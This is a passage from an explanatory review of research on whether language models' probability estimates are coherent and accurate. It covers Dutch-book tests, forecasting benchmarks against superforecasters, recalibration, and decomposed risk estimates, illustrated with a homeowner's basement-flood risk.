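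A model that got all four components right but answered the direct question with 0.35 would have a residual of −0.619 − (−0.814) = 0.195. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A residual can arise because the model's answers vary with the wording or because its judgments really conflict. To tell which, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the three residuals are 0.3, −0.3 and 0, they average to zero, and the problem is noise from rewording. If all three are 0.3, the incoherence is persistent, and asking again won't remove it.

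The variance of each question's residuals across wordings, averaged over the questions, estimates the noise variance σ². The size of the persistent part is found by squaring each question's average residual, taking the mean over the questions, subtracting σ²/3, and taking the square root. The subtraction removes the third of the noise variance that remains after averaging three residuals.

### How seven models did

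In this table, an asterisk marks a persistent residual whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model's own decomposition was closer to the truth than its direct answer.

| Model | Mean residual (log-odds) | Mean gap (percentage points) | Persistent residual | Reasoning tokens per answer | Decomposition closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08* | 400 | 47% |
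| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 500 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27* | 16,900 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 7,200 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28* | 4,400 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 6,700 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35* | 1,100 | 44% |

The best two models are coherent enough for many uses. The comparison used 90 items and found no statistically significant difference between the top two models or among the bottom three, so the models' exact ranking is uncertain.

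Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but most of GLM's was noise. Asking in several wordings and averaging the answers would therefore help more with GLM than with Gemini, whose conflicts mostly remained after rewording. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and far off on a few, so its persistent residual, which gives more weight to large gaps, exceeds its mean residual.

The models were most coherent on synthetic items that stated every number, such as those about news sources or fault diagnosis, where no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. Residuals grew when the prompt replaced the numbers with words such as "usually" and the model had to estimate the numbers itself. Haiku's mean residual on the news-source items rose from 0.02 to 0.38.

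Supplying the numbers wasn't always enough, however. The hardest items came from HoVer, a dataset of claims that combine several facts. One example claims that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that the author's books cover certain subjects. If the second part is false, the whole claim is false, so one term of the sum is 0 and the law reduces to a product of two factors: 0.487 × 0.939 ≈ 0.46. The HoVer items are therefore the closest in the test to a compounded estimate. Haiku's mean residual on them was 0.38 with every number stated and 0.80 with verbal descriptions. GPT-6.1 Sol's were 0.01 and 0.16.

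On these items, Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than their decompositions, and Gemini's tended to be lower. A user therefore can't correct a multiplied estimate by always shifting it in one direction. Even within one model, most of the persistent incoherence varied from item to item.

In every model, larger residuals tended to accompany larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The direct answer's average error was two to five times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when the residual was below 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates of the same quantity can't both be close to the truth if they are far apart. A large residual is still a useful warning because the user can compute it without knowing the truth.

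A small residual is weaker evidence, because even when the direct answer and the decomposition nearly agreed, the direct answer was off by 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds on average, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of that error comes from the verbal items, where a model might take "usually" to mean 70% when the hidden number is 80%.

The table does not support a general rule of trusting the estimate with visible steps when the two estimates disagree. The decomposition was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, and it lowered the average error for just three models, by very little. Among the cases with large residuals, it was closer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. These percentages apply to one step of decomposition on puzzles with a known answer. Testing whether splitting up a forecasting question helps requires real outcomes.

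Longer reasoning didn't make the models' probabilities fit together better either. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and DeepSeek wrote about 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and came third. Models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that drew more reasoning produced probabilities that were neither more nor less coherent. Filbry and colleagues found large gains from reasoning, but the two results are compatible because they compared models with reasoning switched on and off, while all seven models in Potash's test were already reasoning.

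One family of items matters to anyone who wants to use an estimate to choose a precaution. In one item, a table records 500 batteries, their production line, whether a technician charged them slowly or fast, and how many kept their capacity. Among the slowly charged batteries, 59.8% kept their capacity, but technicians mostly used slow charging on the newer line, whose batteries were better anyway. If the technicians charged every battery slowly, the share would be 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 52.6%. Here 0.442 and 0.558 are the two lines' shares of all batteries, and 0.204 and 0.781 are the shares of slowly charged batteries on each line that kept their capacity. The models answered nearly all such questions correctly, but on another item of this type DeepSeek and GLM each gave the uncorrected rate, even though their own component answers implied the right one. A homeowner could run into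 the same mistake when asking how much a backup battery would reduce the risk, if the houses that have one also differ in other ways.

Potash kept the correct answers between 0.1 and 0.9 because near 0 or 1 even careless answers would agree, so the results don't cover risks as small as the homeowner's 1.8%. The items also contain all the relevant evidence, whereas an assistant estimating the chance of a flood has to decide what evidence matters and supply much of it from memory.

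### Bets that can't lose

Economists can test a set of probabilities against all the rules of probability at once, not just the law of total probability, by treating each probability as the price of a bet. If an assistant gives an event a probability of 0.40, then 40 cents should be a fair price for it to either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A set of these bets that loses the assistant money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

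Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to test forecasts of stock returns. They gave a model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. In a particularly bad case, the model gave these answers, with returns measured in standard deviations:

- 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0
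- 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1
- 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1

The first two ranges make up the third, but their probabilities sum to only 0.7833. Someone could buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 26.1 cents and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.2 cents. They would keep the 1.1 cent difference whatever the return, because if it falls between −1 and 1, their winnings exactly cover what they owe, and otherwise no ticket pays out.

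One can find such bets by hand for three events, but for dozens a computer has to search for them. The search is a linear program, a standard problem of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bets then earn Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in outcome j. The program chooses the stakes that maximize the profit in the worst outcome, with the absolute values of the stakes adding up to at most 1.

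The resulting profit is also the smallest amount by which the probabilities must be allowed to change, up or down, to make the set coherent. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date, asking about 14 events for each combination in separate sessions. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's probabilities averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, though the theorem does not imply this.

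The researchers then used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes incoherence worse. Adding questions about two stocks together, or about returns on several days, raised the guaranteed profit. This could have been an artifact, because extra events can only give the program more bets to choose from. So they also compared sets with the same number of events, and those with questions closely linked by logic were still less coherent than the rest. A compounded estimate is also a linked set, since its factors and its total constrain one another.

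Irrelevant remarks sometimes raised the profit about tenfold. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the model significantly less coherent. The largest increases came when the user felt optimistic, and when the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Two relevant additions also raised incoherence, a news headline about the company and an instruction to start from past frequencies. Incoherence fell when the prompt supplied those frequencies already counted.

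Asking for all 14 probabilities in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence, much as a single chat did for the models that Filbry and colleagues tested. Repeating the same question helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical across five attempts. A homeowner who gets 1.8% five times in a row learns only that the assistant's answer is stable, and would have to ask a different but logically related question to find a conflict.

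Researchers can also measure incoherence for events that nobody can score yet. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar. This helps with rare or distant risks, where a record of outcomes may take decades to build up. But the experiments on wording used one model and one kind of question, so the tenfold figure may not hold for a newer assistant or for questions about floods.

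### Negations and lists of alternatives

Some newer systems return a probability instead of text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested one of these "typed-decision" models, Jev, on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, and exactly one was correct. For example, a sentence could support another sentence, contradict it or do neither.

The probabilities that Jev gave to "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average. Random variation between identical requests would produce an error of only 0.013. Li and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and measured its probabilities in two ways. The sum was off by 0.122 for the probabilities it wrote out and by 0.293 for its token probabilities for "yes" and "no". In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probability of "no" was higher than that of "yes"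 for both a statement and its negation. Since both measures come from the same model, this is direct evidence that token probabilities can't simply replace a model's stated estimates.

Jev's small errors added up when there were more than two possibilities. When asked separately about each of the three labels, it gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average, so the average per label was 0.38 instead of the correct one third. This bias doesn't show up in multiple-choice questions, because Jev's answers to those always sum to 1. If an assistant has a similar bias about floods, asking it separately about ten ways for water to get in and adding the answers would count the excess ten times, even if none of the routes overlapped.

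*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found the same kind of mismatch in ordinary assistants. It described 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. GPT-5.4's two answers summed to 110% on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 92%. When a scenario stated the relevant rate, the models repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared. This fits Potash's finding about items that supplied every number.

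Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100% optimism and a sum below 100% pessimism. This reading is doubtful, because the sum is the same whether the model overstates success or failure. In their opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Their formula would score this as pessimistic, though the model favors success. The scores are good evidence that the two answers don't fit together, but they don't show which one is wrong.

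They also tested five models on the conjunction rule, which requires that "A and B" never be more likely than A alone. People often break this rule, but the models did so in only 0% to 10% of cases. However, the rule is easy to satisfy. In the flood example, the storm has a 40% chance, and the storm and the river flood together have a 12% chance. An answer of 35% for both together would satisfy the rule and still be almost three times too high. A compounded estimate can't break the rule, because multiplying by a factor of at most 1 never raises the result.

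The same models did much worse when Cho and Koshiyama gave them evidence of increasing strength. The probability should keep moving in one direction, but in English it moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. This is a more serious problem for a chain of steps, because each factor should depend on the conditions before it. The homeowner can test the 0.25 for the pump by asking, in separate chats, how likely the pump is to fail when the river is just over its bank, a foot over and three feet over. If the answers go down as the water rises, the 0.25 deserves little trust.

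## Estimates scored against real outcomes

Checking whether a model's probabilities are accurate, and not just coherent, requires comparing them with real outcomes. Researchers have scored hundreds of thousands of model forecasts, mostly about politics, economics, business and sport.

### ForecastBench

The main public scoreboard is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks the institute releases questions about future events, so no model can have read the answers during training. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many concern one-off events such as elections. A program generates dataset questions from regularly updated statistics, for example by asking whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

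In July 2024, 39 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, answered 200 of these questions. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096. The 500 members of the public who were surveyed scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

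The institute cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and covered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty that becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlapped a great deal, which is more consistent with parity between AI and human forecasters than with an AI lead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

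Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone. The second objection is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see and discuss one another's forecasts for about half of the nine-day exercise. But they could not keep updating their forecasts afterwards, as superforecasters normally do. Good Judgment also thinks some market questions are too easy to answer from a database, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

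Good Judgment pointed to contests on the forecasting site Metaculus as a fairer test, where it said professionals had beaten the AI systems by a large margin in every quarter. That margin has since almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The bots had trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but in the summer of 2026 they trailed by 0.26, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

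### The market price in the prompt

Good Judgment's more serious objection is that the systems may be copying the market. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, which is already a good probability estimate. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its written reasoning, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

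In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how much forecasters add to the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to significance, beating the market's Brier score by 0.022 and 0.017. Without the correction, both were significantly more accurate than the market, and Dominus argues that this is the right reading because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand.

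The 442 lost to the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown, which would have been a less strict test. Even against that older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built and tuned an agent that searches the web and revises a written summary of the evidence after each search. The agent significantly outperformed a simple baseline made of market prices and historical frequencies. Most of the gain came from dataset questions, and the improvement on market questions alone was not significant.

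No market price exists for a question about one homeowner's basement, so the homeowner needs to know how well models forecast without one. ForecastBench runs some ordinary models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Dominus reports the results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. The median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price scored slightly higher than either, at 70.9. On these questions, most of the ordinary models' apparent skill came from the market price.

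### A chat assistant without search

The finding of parity with superforecasters applies to specialized systems. Cassi's system writes sub-questions and search queries, filters the articles it finds, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ForecastBench has a baseline leaderboard for models without tools or extra training and a separate tournament leaderboard that allows any enhancement.

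Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models in a setting closer to a plain chat. They gave the models 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search results or market prices. They compared each model with a constant forecast equal to the overall share of questions that resolved "yes".

| Forecaster | Brier score, later questions |
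|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 |
| Constant forecast | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 |

The Claude models' forecasts had 11% to 15% less error than the constant forecast, so they clearly contained some information about the individual questions, but not much. Newer versions were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the exact scores are out of date, but a newer model would still lack recent news without search.

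Li and colleagues meant the later questions, which resolved on or after June 30, 2025, to come after every model's training data ended. But they list three Claude models whose training data ran past that date, and Sonnet 4.6's ran to January 2026. The training data for those models could have included some of the answers. This probably didn't help them much, since Opus 4.1 scored best and its data ended in March 2025.

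All four Claude models also had lower Brier scores on weather questions (0.12 to 0.17) than on sports questions (about 0.20). If only 10% of the weather questions resolved "yes", a constant forecast of 10% would score 0.09 without any knowledge of the weather, so the lower scores don't show that the models are good at forecasting it.

A good record in one field may also not carry over to another. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of models on ForecastBench questions. The best model in each group scored between 0.075 and 0.111 on politics, but between 0.210 and 0.247 on finance. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year,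 and it did. One such miss is compatible with good calibration, but underestimating progress every year suggests a bias.

### Joint and conditional events

ForecastBench's original design includes questions that are closer to a compounded estimate. A combination question pairs two ordinary questions and asks for the probability that both events happen, that only the first does, that only the second does, and that neither does. The forecaster has to consider how the events are related. A stock-market record is nearly independent of a Spanish World Cup win, for example, but not of a recession.

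Karger and colleagues found that the models of 2024 were significantly worse at combination questions. They had not asked the superforecasters these questions, so they multiplied the superforecasters' separate probabilities as if the events were independent. With combination questions included, the superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130. This gap of 0.054 was about twice as large as on single questions.

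The 0.130 is a worse result than the models' similar scores on single questions, because uninformed guesses score better on pairs. Exactly one of the four pairs of outcomes happens, so a forecaster who knows nothing can answer 25% to each and score (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.19, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to a single question.

Multiplying good separate estimates beat asking a model for the joint probability, even though the multiplication ignored dependence. This gives compounding only limited support, because Karger and colleagues paired questions from the same source without choosing them to be related. Ignoring dependence therefore probably did less harm than it would with related events such as a storm, a river flood and a pump failure.

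The models in that comparison are now old, but Alexander spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2026 about more recent results. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and in some cases seemed to misunderstand what "conditional" meant. The researchers expected steady improvement, but thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than the top superforecasters. They were working on a new benchmark to measure this.

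In a compounded estimate, every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. Even if an assistant matches superforecasters on ordinary questions, that doesn't show that its 0.25 for "the pump fails, given the storm and the flooded bank" is as good as theirs.

### Confidence in an answer

In many calibration studies, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, not questions about future events, and then ask how confident it is that each answer is correct. That confidence is different from the probability of an event. For example, someone asked for the chance that a fair die lands on six can be 99% confident that their answer, one in six, is correct.

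The two quantities are the same when the answer is a yes-or-no prediction. If an assistant predicts "no flood" with 98% confidence, it has given a flood a 2% chance. But if it answers "1.8%" and says it is 90% confident, it is unclear what the 90% means, because no single winter can show whether 1.8% was the right number. The homeowner should ask what range the 90% refers to.

Reasoning models tend to be overconfident about their answers. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions. It answered 59% of the mathematics problems correctly, with an expected calibration error of 34 percentage points, and 45% of the general questions correctly, with an error of 47 points. Even after training with a reward for accurate confidence, the model was only slightly less confident on harder material. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set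 of problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model rarely giving low-confidence answers before that training, so the reward has few of them to reinforce. They add a stage of training on the model's own answers. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right in 20 of 50 attempts, the target is 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. With this stage added, the calibration error after training fell from 14 to 9 points on mathematics and from 31 to 18 points on general questions.

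Such training teaches a model to give lower confidence to answers that are more likely to be wrong, but it doesn't teach the model how often basements flood. The remaining error of 18 points on unfamiliar questions is also far too large to support a figure like 1.8%.

### Recalibration and training on outcomes

If a forecaster's errors follow a pattern, someone with a record of past forecasts can correct new ones without changing the model. This is called recalibration. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to the past record:

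corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

When a is positive, the correction raises every probability. When b is greater than 1, it pushes probabilities away from 50%, which helps a forecaster who is too cautious. When b is less than 1, it pulls them towards 50%, which helps one who is too extreme. As long as b is positive, the order of the forecasts stays the same, so Platt scaling can't help a model distinguish risky houses from safe ones.

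Small risks are very sensitive to this correction. Suppose the past forecasts lie mostly between 20% and 80%, and the best fit is a = 0 and b = 1.5. A forecast of 40% then becomes 35%, but 1.8% becomes 0.25%, a sevenfold reduction based on hardly any forecasts of that size. A correction can also leave the answer inconsistent with its steps. If the assistant's four factors multiply to 1.8%, they don't explain a corrected answer of 0.25%.

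Recalibration doesn't always help. Murphy found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling for an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro, though preliminary tests with another model had shown small gains. Murphy's agent can't submit a probability below 2%, so it couldn't have given the homeowner an answer of 1.8%.

A developer can instead train the model on resolved events. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B about 7,000 past questions with summaries of the news available at the time, and rewarded its forecasts according to the outcomes. They compared five reward formulas, all proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability estimate. On 965 new questions, training with the logarithmic reward lowered the expected calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043 and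 the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. A constant forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.204.

The rules all give the best expected score to a forecast that matches the true probability, but they penalize errors differently. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the true risk is 1.8% and a model estimates 0.1%, its expected Brier score is only 1.6% worse than a perfect forecast's, but its expected logarithmic loss is 39% worse. Training with the Brier score therefore does little to teach a model to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one. A reward that gave most weight to probabilities near 50% produced the worst calibration of the five, with an error of 0.095.

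Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software built the dataset. The main comparison used one training run per reward. The improvement over the untrained model is large enough to be convincing, but the ranking of the rewards is less certain.

The reward depended only on the final probability. This training can improve an assistant's final estimate of 1.8% without improving the 0.25 factor for the pump, because two factors whose errors cancel out get the same reward as two correct ones.

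### Why small risks are hard to check

Suppose an assistant tells many homeowners that their risk is 1%, but the true risk is 2%. With 100 homeowners, one expects two floods instead of one, a difference that could easily be luck. The number of independent cases needed to detect the error is approximately

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the stated risk and p₁ is the true one. The constant 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real error. For a stated risk of 1% and a true risk of 2%, n is about 800. The table applies the formula to other estimates that are half the true value.

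| Stated chance | True chance | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 20% | 70 |
| 1.8% | 3.6% | 440 |
| 1% | 2% | 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 |

It would take about 440 winters to discover that the homeowner's 1.8% estimate should have been 3.6%. Watching 440 houses for one winter would provide less evidence, because houses on the same river flood in the same storm.

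In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that a language model extracts from market notices improve a statistical model's forecasts of price spikes in Australia. Their final test had 30,720 forecasting points for each time horizon, but only five spikes began during the period, on three days, and the result was inconclusive. The share of points with a spike in the following 24 hours had also fallen to 1.56%, from 14.0% in the development data, so good calibration on the earlier data would have been weak evidence of good calibration in the later period.

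Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, can also hide errors in small probabilities. Turtel and colleagues sorted forecasts into ten bins, so a 1.8% forecast shares a bin with a 9% one. If 5% of an assistant's forecasts are 1.8% when the true probability is 6%, this adds at most about 0.002 to its expected calibration error. An assistant could have an excellent overall score and still understate every small risk by a factor of three. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, but on those questions the forecasters could copy the small probability from the market price.

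The factors of a compounded estimate can be easier to check than the total, because they are usually larger. If the pump's true chance of failure is 0.50 instead of 0.25, the flood risk is 3.6% instead of 1.8%. Detecting that error would take about 440 winters of final outcomes, or about 20 cases in which a severe storm came, the river overtopped its bank, and someone recorded whether the pump failed. By the assistant's factors, those conditions occur in 12% of winters, so 20 cases would take about 170 winters at one house. Records from similar pumps elsewhere could supply them much sooner, but they would test only the pump factor and could not reveal a missing route to a flood, such as the burst pipe.

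## Experiments that compare decomposed estimates with direct ones

Records of pump failures could show whether the 0.25 is accurate, but not whether breaking the flood question into factors gives a better answer than asking for the risk directly. In Potash's test on puzzles with known answers, a model's own decomposition was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases. Other researchers have compared the two methods on real events, and some have built systems in which a language model supplies the factors and a separate program computes the answer.

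### Sub-questions before a forecast

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested a loose kind of decomposition in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The researchers, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about late 2025, such as whether Spain's ten-year government bond would yield less than France's on December 31. For a random 500 of these, an agent wrote three to five sub-questions to help answer the main one. GPT-5 researched each sub-question and gave it a probability. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast, either from the original research alone or with the sub-questions' research and forecasts added.

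| Gemini 3 Pro's forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sub-questions | 0.141 | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| With sub-questions | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies, so 0.026 corresponds to a typical gap of 16 percentage points and 0.008 to a gap of 9. The columns are linked by a formula, in which o is the share of questions that resolved "yes":

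Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + o(1 − o)

The last term is the same in both rows. The whole improvement therefore came from calibration, while discrimination became slightly worse.

The extra material may have improved calibration just by lowering the forecasts. All the models Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved "yes". If so, ordinary recalibration might have achieved the same improvement. The baseline's calibration may also have been poor by chance, since Gemini's calibration error without sub-questions was only 0.013 on the full set of questions.

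Bosse and colleagues resampled the 500 questions 10,000 times, and the forecasts with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the resamples. They call the improvement significant, but the usual two-sided threshold is 97.5%.

The comparison also mixes decomposition with other advantages. The sub-questions brought in a lot of extra research, and no comparison group got the same amount of research without them. The extra research took place on October 23, two days after the original research, when some of the events could already have developed further. Extra computation alone can also help a little. In a test in *CHAIN*, averaging five forecasts from DeepSeek-V3 instead of taking one lowered the Brier score from 0.235 to 0.231.

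Most importantly for compounded estimates, Gemini read the sub-forecasts and then judged the main question as a whole, without multiplying any probabilities. The experiment gives some support to investigating the parts of a question before answering it, but an assistant that worked this way would leave the homeowner with little to audit. It could list a 40% chance of a severe storm and a 30% chance that the river then floods, then answer 2% or 5% with no calculation connecting the numbers.

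Step-by-step reasoning, an even looser form of decomposition, has a mixed record on real events. *CHAIN* reports that it lowered the average Brier score of three older models on four sets of forecasting questions, for example from 0.244 to 0.220 for DeepSeek-V3. On four other sets, it barely helped GPT-4o-mini and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.242 to 0.256, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

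### Multiplying population statistics

The experiments with business students favored decomposition, but each conditional probability in them involved only one related event. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) checked how accurately their own annotators handled longer chains. The annotators estimated the sizes of 100 groups, such as the government workers in a certain city, whose true sizes were in census or university records. Each group had about four defining attributes. The annotators found a statistic for each attribute online, without looking at the records, and combined the statistics. Their estimates were off by 22% on average.

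That is a good result for a four-step chain, and it shows that people can reach an accurate figure by multiplying. But the annotators multiplied statistics they had looked up rather than judgments, and Zheng and colleagues didn't ask them for direct estimates to compare.

The check was meant to validate the reference answers for BRANCH, a system that estimates how many people in the world match the personal details in a piece of text. If someone writes that she is a mother, works in tech and lives in a certain town, and only a few people fit that description, an acquaintance could identify her. BRANCH has a language model order the details and decide which earlier details each one depends on. The model then turns each conditional probability into a separate question, such as what percentage of the town's tech workers are mothers, and answers it from memory. A Python program multiplies the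 answers by the town's population.

Zheng and colleagues counted an estimate as a success if it was within a factor of five of the annotators' figure. GPT-4o succeeded on 42% of the texts when it answered directly, on 55% when it reasoned step by step, and on 67% with BRANCH. The reasoning model o3-mini succeeded on 59% with step-by-step reasoning and on 73% with BRANCH. BRANCH's advantage was largest for texts with at least four details, where o3-mini succeeded on 74% with BRANCH and 55% without it.

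Conditioning explains part of this. About a quarter of the step-by-step errors that Zheng and colleagues examined came from treating dependent details as independent. In one case, o3-mini used a 10% rate of social anxiety for a writer who was also autistic, when the rate among autistic people was about 50%. BRANCH makes the model specify what each factor depends on, which makes this mistake less likely.

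This is the strongest evidence here that multiplying a model's own factors can be more accurate than asking it for the answer directly. However, the reference answers somewhat favor BRANCH because annotators built them with the same kind of factorization. The task also suits the method because governments publish statistics such as the percentage of people who do a certain job or live in a certain town, and o3-mini's estimates of such single statistics were off by only 17% on average. Other questions may depend on statistics that nobody publishes, such as the percentage of basement pumps that fail after a river floods.

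Even on this favorable task, BRANCH with o3-mini was typically off by a factor of four. Four errors of 17% in the same direction would not quite double the product, so most of the error must come from other sources, probably the harder conditional percentages and the choice of which details to count.

When GPT-4o ran the whole procedure five times, the spread of its estimates for a text was about as large as their average. The average was a success 86% of the time when the estimates varied less than usual, but only 49% of the time when they varied more, so wide variation is a useful warning. Andrews and Sarkar found that repeating a direct question mostly produced the same answer, so the homeowner may learn more by asking an assistant to build the chain from scratch in several new chats.

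A BRANCH user can read every question, answer and dependence, and can rely on the arithmetic, but the percentages come from the model's memory unless the user looks them up. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) points out that software could use BRANCH's output as a target when rewriting a text to protect the writer's privacy. That would rely more heavily on the estimates than a reader does, because the software would tend to pick rewrites for which BRANCH overestimates how many people fit the text.

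### Fitting numbers to rough judgments

BRANCH asks a language model for exact percentages. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, assumed that models are bad at those but can make rough judgments when a situation is fully described. Applied to the flood question, their system would work like this:

1. The model describes ten situations in which the basement floods and ten in which it stays dry. It condenses them into factors, such as the river level and the state of the pump, each with a few possible values. It drops any factor that favors neither outcome.
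2. A program draws 128 random combinations of these values. The model rates a flood under each combination on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the program converts the ratings to 0%, 20%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100%.
3. The program fits a probability to each factor value, so that the combined probabilities match the ratings as closely as possible.
4. The model reads the homeowner's own description and decides which factor values it implies, a step known as entailment. If the description leaves a factor open, the program treats all its values as equally likely and averages over them.
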